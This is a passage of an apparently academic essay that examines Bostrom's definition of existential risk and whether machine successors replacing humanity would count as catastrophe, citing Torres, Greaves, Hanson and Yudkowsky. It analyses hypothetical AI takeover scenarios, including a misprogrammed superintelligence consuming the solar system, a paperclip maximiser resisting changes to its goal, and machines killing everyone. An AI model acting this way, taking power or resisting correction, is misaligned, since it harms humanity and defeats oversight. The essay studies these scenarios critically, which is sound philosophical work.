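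This works for aliens who never meet us, but it gives an odd result for aliens who do. Bostrom lists conquest by extraterrestrials as an existential disaster. Suppose the conquerors were wise and happy, and used our part of the universe as well as we ever could have. The definition would still count this as a disaster, because no intelligent life from Earth would remain. If equally wise and happy machines built on Earth did the same, it would not necessarily be a disaster. Moravec had a reason to care about the difference, since he thought robots would inherit human culture, but Bostrom gives no reason in the paper.

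Bostrom also leaves "intelligent life" undefined. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, asks what would follow if a long volcanic winter killed all the humans but spared the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are surely intelligent to some degree, so intelligent life from Earth would have survived. The natural reply is that its potential would be much smaller, but then "potential" would need a definition too.

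Bostrom's definition does not mention consciousness, which matters for how it classifies machines. Leslie's clever computers that feel nothing would be intelligent, and if we are willing to call any machine alive, the definition gives no obvious reason to exclude them. Greaves concludes that the best definition of existential catastrophe as a kind of extinction is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Adding "sentient" to Bostrom's definition would have dealt with Leslie's worry.

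Greaves needs the word "premature" because all life will end eventually, if only when usable energy runs out. Bostrom knew this, and thought it would be misleading to call such an ending an existential risk, since humanity could by then have realised a good part of its potential. So Bostrom does not treat every annihilation as a disaster, although "annihilate" looks like the most straightforward word in the definition. On his account, extinction is so bad because of the future it prevents.

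The loss of potential has to be permanent. A dark age would not qualify if humanity recovered from it, and neither would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. Torres thinks this is too strict, because by this definition a civilisation that spent a billion years in ruins and then recovered would not have suffered an existential disaster.

In 2002, Bostrom describes humanity's potential in largely technological terms. He uses "posthuman" for a society of highly enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives, and he counts a permanent failure to reach that condition as an existential disaster. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that this makes a posthuman future obligatory when it should only be possible. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist might say life fulfils its potential when people go back to hunting and gathering, and that no fact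 could settle the dispute.

The complaint matters for replacement by machines. Bostrom's definition counts it as an existential disaster if people live on Earth in peace and good health for the next billion years but never become posthuman, yet not necessarily if they die out next century and splendid machines take over. Anyone who values the human species will think this is backwards.

Figures from the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom later directed, help to explain the ranking. The institute estimated that a billion people living on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, would amount to about 10¹⁶ human lives. If minds ran on computers throughout the part of the universe that people could reach, there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. On those figures, a billion good years on Earth would realise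 about one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible. Nearly all of that potential consists of minds in computers, so a definition meant to protect it could hardly require human bodies.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes, and machines appear in all four. The class names are inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on general relativity.

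| Class | What happens | Where machines come in |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Self-copying nanotechnology destroys the biosphere; a badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | A limited superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | An upload takes over; a flawed superintelligence takes over; a small group controls the first superintelligence |
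| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | Evolution among uploads and machines wears away human values |

Bostrom ranks the bangs roughly by probability and puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. In this scenario, robots the size of bacteria feed on organic matter and copy themselves until nothing else is left. They would outlive humanity and humans would have made them, so they satisfy the argument from descent. But nobody would call them intelligent, so they are plainly not the kind of successor the definition protects.

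Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into an enormous calculator to get the answer, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its makers mistakenly turned a minor goal into its supreme one, not because it is malicious.

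One of the shrieks involves an upload, a machine mind that was once a person. In Bostrom's account, the upload keeps the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It improves itself repeatedly, like Good's ultraintelligent machine, and becomes far more powerful than everyone else. It may then prevent other people from uploading. The resulting world might reflect "one particular egoistical upload's preferences", and at worst would be "worse than worthless".

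The strongest reason for calling replacement a continuation seemed to be that somebody literally survives the change, as this upload does. Bostrom still calls the outcome a disaster, because nearly everything else that a posthuman world might have contained is lost. He objects on similar grounds to a small group controlling the first superintelligence, since the group might hold mistaken religious or ethical convictions and could impose them forever.

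Bostrom gives only one sentence, among the shrieks, to a flawed superintelligence that takes over. The only fault he mentions is that it would carry out goals its makers had given it by mistake.

Bostrom does not treat superintelligence as a disaster in itself. He wants people to develop it early, because it could advise on policy and reduce the danger from nanotechnology, and he mentions a friendly superintelligence as one possible form of world government. In his categories of "shrieks" and "whimpers", whether a machine future counts as a catastrophe depends almost entirely on what the machines are like. Leslie's 1999 list did not make this distinction.

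The four classes also have no clear place for a gradual extinction that leaves no successors. Bostrom leaves a gradual loss of human fertility, and supporters of voluntary extinction who hope that people will stop having children, off his list of bangs because they seem too unlikely. That implies that they would otherwise belong there, but a bang is fairly sudden, and a species could dwindle over centuries. The other classes don't fit either, since a crunch requires human life to continue, and shrieks and whimpers require a posthuman civilisation.

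The opening case is the same slow decline, except that machines remain. If the machines count as intelligent life, no extinction has occurred in Bostrom's sense, and we have to ask what they are doing with the future. If they don't count, the case is a disaster that doesn't quite fit any of his four definitions.

### Does the calculator count?

Immediately after his formal definition, Bostrom writes that an existential risk is "one where humankind as a whole is imperiled". Torres treats this as a second definition, because it is about humans while the formal one is about any intelligent life from Earth. An asteroid that killed everyone would satisfy both definitions, but a takeover by admirable machines might satisfy only the second.

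The passage where Bostrom introduces global risks is also unclear on this point. He says that a global risk affects "the whole of humankind (and our successors)". The brackets make it hard to tell whether a risk must affect both groups or whether harm to humankind is enough. A disaster that kills the humans and spares the machines is global only on the second reading.

Bostrom calls the machine in the calculator example superintelligent, and people on Earth built it, so it seems to count as Earth-originating intelligent life that has survived. Yet he lists the scenario as a bang, in which all such life goes extinct.

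One way to make sense of this is that a machine built from scratch doesn't count as Earth-originating intelligent life. The calculator case is then a bang, as Bostrom says. But Moravec's robots don't count either, however wise or happy they are, and neither do the machines in the opening case. Replacement by anything except altered or uploaded humans would then be a disaster by definition, a much more conservative view than people usually attribute to Bostrom.

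If machines count as intelligent life from Earth, the calculator belongs among the shrieks, with the flawed superintelligence, because intelligent life survives but its potential is destroyed. Replacement by Moravec's robots might then not be a disaster, provided the robots did something more valuable than calculating.

One could defend the example by saying that only a calculating device is left by the end, and that it need not be intelligent, just as a pocket calculator isn't. That defence doesn't extend to the general entry, which covers any superintelligence whose faulty goals "lead it to annihilate humankind", because such a machine could easily remain intelligent afterwards.

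Bostrom's footnotes contain the same uncertainty. In note 7, he says that posthumans are beings "that we might one day be able to become". This definition seems to include uploads and enhanced people but not Moravec's robots, which people would build rather than become. In note 11, however, a machine can be posthuman even if no human became it. Bostrom discusses a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He says it would have to be very limited, or it would "itself count as some form of posthumanity" and the outcome would be a shriek.

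Note 11 is attached to the section on crunches and describes something very like a crunch, but Bostrom uses the word "whimper", probably by mistake.

In a footnote attached to the shrieks, Bostrom dismisses as extremely unlikely the idea that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate people in a conventional war. If he had not counted victorious robots as intelligent life, he would more naturally have mentioned them among the bangs. The footnote's position is weak evidence, but it agrees with note 11, as does his remark that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly "without being replaced by some other civilization". He evidently thought of replacement as different from plain extinction.

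On balance, the reading that includes machines seems better, though it means the calculator was wrongly listed among the bangs. The Future of Humanity Institute later adopted this reading openly. It explained that "humanity" doesn't mean *Homo sapiens*, and that if people were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines", this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. It might be one if the machines had a far worse quality of life than humans. But the phrase "replace ourselves" suggests that people do the replacing. This leaves open whether it would be a catastrophe if machines replaced people who would rather stay.

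### Where value comes in

Bostrom admits that parts of his catalogue depend on value judgments. A shriek is an outcome that falls within a narrow band of what is "possible and desirable", and he says that we can't identify the shrieks unless we know what is desirable. He thinks his examples would qualify on most reasonable views. That is plausible for the egoistical upload, since few people would choose to have one stranger's whims govern the universe.

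Whether an outcome counts as a whimper depends on a similar judgement about "the things we value". Bostrom doesn't say whose values these are, and the classification of some successors depends heavily on the answer. Moravec might see a civilisation of brilliant machines without friendship or humour as a triumph, while many other people would call it a whimper.

Even classifying an event as a bang requires a judgement about value. Bostrom considers the possibility that everyone becomes "illuminated" and commits suicide or stops having children. He recalls Silenus, who told King Midas that it was better never to have existed, and Schopenhauer, who argued for a similar view. If they were right, Bostrom says, voluntary extinction would not be an existential disaster. His definition of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not being alive. If the people who chose extinction were wrong,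 their "erroneous collective suicide" would be a disaster.

This is a large concession, because it means that even if we knew everyone had peacefully declined to have children, we couldn't use the definition to decide whether that was a disaster without first settling the value of life. If that is true even of extinction that leaves nothing behind, it must also be true of replacement. Leslie's negative utilitarians could accept Bostrom's whole framework and still prefer a future of machines that feel nothing.

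Another difficulty is that many people now alive don't want to die and would like to become posthuman themselves. Bostrom notes that someone might therefore think a desirable posthuman world should contain as many of today's people as possible. Almost everyone alive in 2002 would be dead eighty years later, so on that view even a smooth transition at that point would be a major existential risk, unless doctors learned to extend life or people had their bodies frozen before then.

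In another footnote Bostrom applies the same reasoning to ordinary deaths, which then numbered about 150,000 a day. If the survival of today's people makes up a large part of what is desirable, he says, those deaths are part of a potentially existential disaster that is already happening. He does not endorse this view, and says that it involves "a profound axiological problem" (one about what is valuable) that he will not try to resolve.

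He had good reason to be careful. If living people's interests decide the matter, a world that stays human for ever is also a disaster for them, because they will die in it. Those interests may count against replacing people with machines, but they also give people a reason to hurry towards machines that might save them.

Bostrom's value judgements also affect his estimate of the danger. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. That figure and Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent for extinction within five centuries cover different outcomes. Bostrom's includes futures in which humans survive but never become posthuman, and leaves out those in which humans disappear and worthy successors flourish.

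### Torres and the uploaded extremist

In a 2015 essay, Torres tests both versions of the definition against imaginary cases. In one, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that is wiser, healthier and kinder. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. If an existential risk is a danger to the human species, this counts as a catastrophe, even though the outcome seems very good. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. The formal definition doesn't count the case as a catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth is thriving.

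The formal definition does much worse with the Problem of Bad Extinction. Suppose the first upload comes from a religious extremist. It copies itself into a large population whose members think far faster than people do. They make themselves superintelligent without giving up their beliefs, and they destroy humanity. They then develop advanced technology, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on.

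By Bostrom's definition, no existential disaster has occurred, even though the extremists have murdered everybody. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and it has done very well on a transhumanist view of potential, which emphasises technology and growth. Torres thinks any satisfactory definition should count the killing as a catastrophe. This objection does not depend on believing that humans must never give way to machines. In the same essay, Torres mentions having written about scenarios in which annihilation by future AIs might be "morally recommendable".

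Bostrom could answer with his own upload scenario, since a universe full of copies of one extremist sounds like a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and therefore a shriek. This is a fair reply to the story as Torres tells it, but Torres could easily change the story so that the killers' descendants abandon their religion, become as varied as people are now, and produce better music. There would then be nothing wrong with the later civilisation, even though everybody on Earth would still have been killed.

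Greaves suggests a better reply, though she is not answering Torres. She argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view", provided that the newcomers had the qualities that make humans special, namely intelligence and sentience. On this account, the most important thing is that the long future contains many beings whose lives go well. That future could even begin with machines that feel nothing, if they later created such beings.

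Someone who takes this view can agree that the extremists committed the worst crime in history and still deny that it was an existential catastrophe, in the sense of a loss of most of the future's value. About eight billion people are alive now, and even the institute's cautious estimate allows for 10¹⁶ future lives. If equally good lives replace all the lost future ones, the deaths of those now living amount to less than a millionth of the total.

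This is consistent, and it is the best defence of the definition. It also has a drawback, which shows in Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without existential disaster. The improved version of the extremists' universe is an okay outcome. Bostrom can still condemn the murders, because he adds that the rule isn't absolute and that there are other moral aims, but the rule itself would give nobody a reason to prevent them.

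*Endgame Philosophy* criticizes Bostrom for setting the threshold for existential risk too high, since the genocide of a single people falls below it. Bostrom can reply that a genocide, however terrible, need not threaten all of humanity. He can't give that reply about the extremists, who kill all of humanity and still fall below the threshold.

Torres tentatively proposed a revised definition, in which an existential risk is a catastrophe for either "our current population or any future population that we care about". The massacre then counts, because it destroys the current population, and the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* doesn't, because we would be glad to become such a species. Torres wanted both results, but the definition makes the answer depend on which future populations a person cares about. Moravec cared about the robots and Weizenbaum was appalled by them, so the same takeover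 would be an existential risk for Weizenbaum but not for Moravec.

Perhaps some of this is unavoidable. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans, and the same seems true of its extinction. But Greaves's defence works only for people who distinguish existential catastrophe from the death of humankind. Bostrom conflates the two in the sentence after his definition, and he later uses "the destruction of humankind" to justify a pre-emptive attack on a country developing dangerous nanotechnology.

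### Five futures

The five cases below show the differences. In the first, everyone chooses to become an upload and nobody keeps a human body. The second is the gentle form of Moravec's inheritance, in which robots look after people in comfort until the last person dies of old age. The third is Bostrom's calculator. In the fourth, businesses run by unconscious machines slowly outgrow everything else, and the last humans die peacefully several centuries from now. In the fifth, machines kill everyone tomorrow and then build a civilisation that we would admire.

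The column for the literal definition is based on the assumptions that machines can count as intelligent life and that "potential" means the power to discover, build and spread. The next column also requires a future worth having. The last column covers only people alive now.

| Future | Does the species survive? | Letter of the definition | "Desirable" reading | People alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
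| Everyone chooses to upload | No | No disaster | No disaster if the uploads live well | Good, if an upload is the same person |
| Robots inherit peacefully | No | No disaster | Depends on the robots' lives and values | Comfortable, but they miss the posthuman future |
| The calculator | No | Disaster | Disaster | Disaster |
| Unconscious machines run everything | No | No disaster | Disaster | Little direct harm |
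| Machines kill everyone, then flourish | No | No disaster | No disaster, unless the killing counts against it | Disaster |

The calculator is the only future that is bad in every column, because it ends the species, kills people who want to live, and leaves nothing anyone would want except the answer to a math problem. It is a good warning about careless programming but a poor test of the definition, because Bostrom could use it without deciding whether he cared about the species, the people or the value of what came next.

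If everyone uploads their mind, whether they survive depends on whether an upload is the same person. If it is only a copy, everyone has died by mistake, much as in Bostrom's erroneous collective suicide, though they have left excellent successors. The outcome counts the same under the formal definition in both cases.

The peaceful inheritance and the massacre could lead to exactly the same civilisation. If they do, only the last column distinguishes them, since the wording of the definition and a concern for the quality of the future cannot. Yet Bostrom couldn't simply add the interests of the living to his definition, because in the form he considers, they would also make a smooth transition in eighty years' time a disaster. Under a weaker rule, a future might be judged worse if machines killed people to bring it about, but not if people simply died before it arrived. He doesn't propose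 such a rule in the paper, but it would distinguish Moravec's gentle robots from robots that murder people.

Unconscious machines raise the opposite problem, since they could take over without anyone suffering or dying early. They would be intelligent, come from Earth, and might build far more than humans ever could, so by the letter of the definition nothing would have gone wrong. Bostrom nevertheless feared something close to this. In an appendix on evolution, he warned that the activities that succeed in future might involve no consciousness at all. He could call that future a whimper only because it would lack what people value, and the machines would have no experiences to make up for the loss.

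## From who the successors are to what they value, 2001 to 2009

Moravec could have called the unconscious businesses in that fourth future humanity's children, because people would have founded them. He expected such children to share human goals and values. Around the turn of the century, Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who all took intelligent machines as seriously as he did, gave reasons to doubt this. Hanson and Bostrom thought competition might remove human values from later generations of machines, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the first generation might never have them. In either case, the machines' human origin would not guarantee a future worth having.

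### Eleven steps to a whimper

The appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the argument from competition in eleven steps, which he calls a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. The first three explain why people overlook the danger. Earth's history is poor evidence of where evolution usually leads, because anyone who can wonder about this must live on a planet where evolution produced somebody able to wonder. People may still assume that evolution generally leads to something better, since on Earth it led from simple replicators to human beings. Bostrom also thought humans were still evolving, but too slowly for people to notice, because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so.

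Machines and uploads would remove that constraint. An artificial mind can copy itself almost at once if it has the hardware. It can also predict which traits will succeed and adopt them before its rivals drive it out.

Bostrom worries about people he calls hobbyists, who spend some of their resources on things they enjoy that bring no return. Their competitors spend everything on growth and gradually pull ahead. Bostrom considers the objection that humans and other primates evolved to play, and replies that play presumably gave an advantage in the conditions where it evolved. People now value it for its own sake, but nothing guarantees that the activities that give an advantage in future will be ones anybody would value today. Those activities "may not even be associated with any consciousness".

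Leslie had doubted whether clever computers would feel anything. Bostrom's version of this worry is more troubling in one respect, because it applies even if the first machines are conscious. Later generations might lose consciousness if it uses resources and gives them no advantage.

Bostrom drafted a fuller version, *The Future of Human Evolution*, in 2001 and published it in 2004. It describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, uploads find it cheaper to buy standard modules for mental tasks than to do the tasks themselves. They hand over one task after another until the economy is more complex than ever but nobody in it experiences anything. In the other, the minds remain conscious but have little to enjoy, and their lives might consist of repetitive work with no breaks. People may have evolved wit and music partly to impress one another, and minds that could inspect each other directly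 would have less need of either.

The first of these stories has the same structure as Moravec's surgery, in that no single contract removes the person, but by the end there may be no person left. Moravec's surgeon tries to reproduce each part exactly, whereas the uploads replace each part with whatever does the job most cheaply.

The argument works only if enjoyment makes a mind less competitive. A mind that loves its work loses nothing by enjoying it, and if pleasure helps minds learn well, competition would preserve it. Nobody knows whether pleasure has that role. The argument shows that competition could remove what people value, but not that it would. Bostrom claimed only that this outcome had a significant probability, and he gave no figure.

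### Falling behind and dying out

In the next three steps, Bostrom distinguishes two ways hobbyists could lose. They might own a shrinking share of all wealth while still growing richer, or their possessions might shrink until the hobbyists die out.

The figures in this example are invented. Two groups start with equal wealth. The investors reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year. The hobbyists spend a little less than a hundredth of their wealth each year on music and grow by 9 per cent. After *t* years, the hobbyists' wealth as a fraction of the investors' is (1.09/1.10)^*t*, which is about 0.40 after 100 years and 0.01 after 500. The third column of the table gives the hobbyists' wealth if both groups can grow without limit. The last column applies the same shares to a total that never grows, so one group can gain only what the other loses.

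| Years | Hobbyists' share of the total | Their wealth with unlimited growth | Their wealth if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 29% | about 5,500 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 1% | about 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |

With unlimited growth, the hobbyists are displaced only in relative terms. After a century, they spend about 25 times as much on music each year as both groups together owned at the start. If the total is fixed, they lose 98 per cent of what they had over 500 years.

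Bostrom thought that nearly perfect enforcement of property rights would keep the loss relative. Even then, he said, the result might be a whimper if enough potential was lost to types that people don't regard as valuable. In the illustration, the investors end up with 99 per cent of everything, and if their lives are worthless, that share of the wealth is wasted. What the hobbyists have would still delight someone who compares it with the past. But Bostrom's definition of a whimper compares the outcome with what might have been, and by that standard it looks like a disaster.

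Wealth can't grow by 9 per cent a year for long, since five centuries of such growth would multiply it by about five billion billion. Eventually the two groups will want the same matter and energy, and the last column will then be a better guide unless something protects the hobbyists' property. Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce property rights over cosmic distances. He feared that without enforcement, the more efficient types would drive the hobbyists to extinction.

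The same distinction applies to humans living beside machines. In Clarke's pleasant future, a million people keep their wilderness while the machines go on to greater things, so the displacement is relative. The passage about marsupials that alarmed Joy describes absolute displacement, because the robots bid up the price of necessities until people can't afford to live. Humanity becomes negligible in both cases, so both count as replacement, but people have much reason to complain only in the second.

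### One agent at the top

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. A government could, for example, tax those who have no hobbies enough for the hobbyists to compete. In the illustration, an annual tax of about 0.9 per cent on the investors' wealth would cut their growth to 9 per cent and keep each group's share steady.

That is a small tax, but somebody has to be able to collect it. If one society taxes its investors and its neighbour doesn't, the first society grows more slowly and falls behind, just as the hobbyists fell behind the investors. The hobbyists might have enough power to impose the tax at the start, when they own half of everything, but after 500 years they would have to impose it on people who own 99 per cent. Bostrom likewise warned that once such a process was under way, it might be difficult or impossible to halt.

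He concluded that the only reliable protection might be a singleton, his term for a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. His examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and he said that either could contain many different independent groups.

However, a singleton has no outside rival to correct its mistakes, whereas a competitive world makes many small mistakes and discards some of them. In the same paper, Bostrom lists a misguided world government that permanently stops progress among the crunches, and a repressive global regime among the shrieks. Both are singletons. People who create a singleton to prevent a slow loss of what they value are therefore betting that they can choose its aims well at the outset, since even one mistake could last for ever.

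A singleton might also fail to control its most distant members. Bostrom's doubt about enforcing property rights between stars applies equally to collecting taxes there. Hanson had already studied how difficult this would be.

### Hanson's colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to predict how advanced civilisations would settle the galaxy. Several astronomers had argued from a kind of natural selection that the settlers would be peaceful. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their weapons, leaving the galaxy to those least inclined to conquer it. Michael Papagiannis likewise expected the survivors to be stable, "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Like Moravec, who was confident in his robots, these astronomers assumed that the successors would deserve their place.

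Hanson accepted that selection would decide the matter but thought it would select for something else. In his model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. If the colonists on the frontier were multiplying while keeping pace with one another, some could trade some growth for speed, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until there is no growth left to trade. At that point a colony launches a huge number of seeds, and on average one survives to found another colony.

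If a colony that spends all its resources on seeds produces exactly one successor on average, a colony that spends some of them on music produces fewer than one, and its line disappears from the frontier. This holds whether its ancestors were humans or machines, and however kind they were. Hanson assumed only that the colonists' values would vary or change enough for selection to act on them. To reply, Moravec would have to argue that the values of humanity's mind children won't vary that much, but he had predicted that the machines would have to keep adapting.

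The machines in the opening case are also spreading from star to star. Even if the first ones are thoughtful and fond of people, those on the frontier many generations later may care only about arriving first.

Bostrom cites Hanson's paper in his section on whimpers for the fear that a colonisation race could burn up the resources of space. Hanson's own results are a little less bleak. He expected the frontier to move on and leave large, quiet regions with vast unused resources. Any hobbyists who remained there might live well, but Hanson thought very few colonists would stay so far back, and that the stragglers would be in a great hurry to catch up.

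Hanson also thought that policing the frontier would take enormous resources. In a March 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai suggested that other nearby colonists might act as enforcers. Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A singleton would therefore need to settle its rules before the first seeds left.

*Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, raises a problem for Hanson's model. Selection needs many generations, and his colonists go through many because they travel only short distances between settlements. If ships can travel much further before they stop, only a few generations separate the first settlers from the last, and competition has less chance to change them. The same problem applies to Bostrom's hobbyists if they live among the stars, but not if they are uploads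 on Earth who copy themselves every few minutes.

### The paperclip machine

Competition wears values away gradually, but designers could also leave them out from the start by mistake. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives what has since become the standard example, a superintelligence whose one goal is to make paperclips. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

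Bostrom first mentions paperclips in the paper to show that a very intelligent machine could have a completely arbitrary goal. He returns to them when he considers what might happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake. The calculator in his 2002 paper was at least meant to answer a question somebody had asked, but hardly anyone would consider a universe of paperclips progress, even with a generous view of what machines might value.

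Moravec had expected household robots to love their owners, and the robots' descendants to keep many human priorities. Bostrom also saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to serve people, but he denied that a machine would be devoted to them just because it was intelligent or had human makers. "Artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives", he wrote, and it would be up to the designers to specify the motives at the start.

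He thought superintelligent machines might be much better than people at working out what is right, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. Designers could ask a machine to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, but the machine would also need to have the goal of using that answer.

Bostrom recommended friendliness as the machine's top goal. He left the details open but argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures on Earth, should receive a significant share of the benefits. His 2002 definition gave no obvious grounds for condemning machines that killed everyone and then flourished. A machine with this goal would have no reason to do this, because those it was meant to serve included the people it would be killing.

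Bostrom also argued that a friendly machine would stay friendly. If you want something and know that changing your goals would make it less likely to happen, you have a reason not to change them. Someone who cares about you won't take a pill that would make him want to hurt you. Bostrom didn't think this argument necessarily applied to humans, who have many competing desires and often no clear top goal, but people could build a machine to which it did.

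This directly answers the argument from competition, because stable goals would protect machines from the drift that he and Hanson had described. A hobbyist with stable goals could avoid the handicap in the illustration by postponing her music. For 500 years she would invest as the investors do, and at the end she would still own half of everything and could start to enjoy it. Competition couldn't remove her love of music, because that love wouldn't affect her behaviour in the meantime. This works only if the race ends and her goals are stable. Hanson's model assumes enough variety or change in values for selection to act on, so the disagreement is largely about whether machines can keep their goals intact through a great many copies.

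Stability also preserves mistakes. Bostrom worried about a "false utopia", a future that looks desirable when people choose it but lacks something essential. They couldn't then recover what was missing, because the machine would keep pursuing the same goal.

### What one missing value could do

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right values by itself, but he had given up that view by 2001. In *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 blog post, he wrote that any future would "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it had "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they change their minds about morality.

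Yudkowsky gives three examples of a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one. The first has no sense of boredom, so it finds the single best experience and repeats it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but puts no value on experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure the third is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

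The third mind resembles the computers that worried Leslie, and it would satisfy anyone who cared only about continued achievement. The first two might well be conscious. They show that even a reliable test for consciousness could accept successors that most people would regard as a waste of a galaxy.

In the essay, Yudkowsky hopes for a civilisation of strange beings who look nothing like him, enjoy pleasures he couldn't understand and live lives he couldn't follow. He thinks this will happen only if they inherit enough of what humans care about, and that otherwise the future will be dull. He would probably be content with Moravec's robots as Moravec described them, but he denies that people would get such robots just by building clever machines and releasing them.

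He imagines an opponent who thinks it bigoted to judge other minds by human standards. He replies that the opponent is using human standards too, because some humans want a varied and surprising universe or respect minds unlike their own, while a paperclip maker does neither. There is no reason to expect a wonderful future if nobody who wants one has the power to bring it about.

This argument is probably the best reply anyone has made to Moravec, who was tired of the human soap opera and wanted more interesting stories. A taste for interesting stories is one of the values the machines would have to inherit. The future he wanted didn't require human bodies or manners, but somebody would have to make sure that the machines cared about what he cared about.

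The claim that losing a single value would ruin everything is harder to accept. Yudkowsky says that a full defence of it depends on three quarters of what he had written for the blog, and the essay mostly states the conclusion. His examples all involve one mind that controls everything and pursues its goal without limit. If many different minds shared the future, one that liked repetition would fill only its own part. Competition might then put hobbies at risk, but that is Bostrom's argument.

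The claim may also be too strong. People disagree about religion, freedom and what makes a life worthwhile, and some would leave out things that others consider essential. If the smallest error is fatal, a future shaped by someone else's values might be nearly as bad as one filled with paperclips. Yudkowsky says that there is more than one value whose loss could be fatal, but that not every loss would be. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it leaves designers without a list of the values they must get right.

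### Hanson on changed descendants

Hanson told Yudkowsky at the time that he had read all the supporting posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so of course it looks fortunate. This explains, without appealing to luck, why humans approve of human values. Another species could say the same about its own values, and someone who notices this may feel less strongly that the universe must go on pleasing humans.

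In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the behaviour of humanity's descendants would depend partly on their "personalities", meaning their goals, plans and other tendencies. Some might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might try to disturb very little. He thought the mixture would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. He therefore agreed with Bostrom that coordination could change the outcome, but this does not imply that people today should coordinate to make their descendants resemble them.

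Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an undated summary of a podcast interview, reports him as arguing that people should think of AI as their descendants, and that its replacing humans may be part of civilisation's natural evolution. The word "descendants" recalls Moravec, who reassured people that their machine children would share their values. Hanson's view still counts AIs as descendants if their values change a good deal.

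History gives this view some support. A medieval monk would be horrified by much of what people value today, but few people today think this would entitle him to call their existence a catastrophe. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarises one of their premises as the claim that knowing how natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Natural selection produced human minds, so the premise seems to apply to human descendants as well as to machines. Anyone who uses it to argue against machine successors has to explain why the same uncertainty about great-grandchildren is tolerable.

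The likeliest explanation is that the monk and his descendants have the same kind of brain. They disagree about God and marriage, but all of them get bored, love their children and enjoy a joke, and those shared feelings have limited how far their values could drift apart. A machine might not have any of these feelings. Hanson's comparison is therefore more reassuring if machines trained by people would acquire something else that limits how far their values drift from ours. His own frontier colonists are a difficult case for the comparison, because selection might leave them interested only in speed, and few ancestors would be pleased with such descendants.

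### Who changed the question

The dates count against crediting Bostrom with turning attention from what successors are to what they value, even though he defined the risk in terms of intelligent life from Earth and its potential. Drexler had written in the 1980s that replicators could be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable, and Leslie's question about consciousness dates from 1996. Hanson announced his paper on colonisation to a mailing list on 17 March 1998, and thanked Bostrom for comments in the version of that July. By 2001, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about machine goals through his own work.

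Bostrom acknowledges much of this in his 2002 paper. He refers readers to Hanson's paper for the colonisation race and to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for a fuller analysis of badly programmed superintelligence. He cites Yudkowsky again when he suggests that a friendly superintelligence could be a singleton. These writers also knew one another's work before it was published. Hanson and Bostrom thanked each other, and both thanked a reader, Curt Adams. Because this small circle shared ideas in conversation and by email, the publication dates do not show who first persuaded whom.

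There is also little sign that the definition prompted the later work. The 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky on friendliness, and the 2002 paper only on the other existential risks that a superintelligence might help reduce. *Value is Fragile* doesn't mention existential risk or Bostrom, and relies almost entirely on Yudkowsky's earlier posts. Yudkowsky could have absorbed the definition without citing it, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

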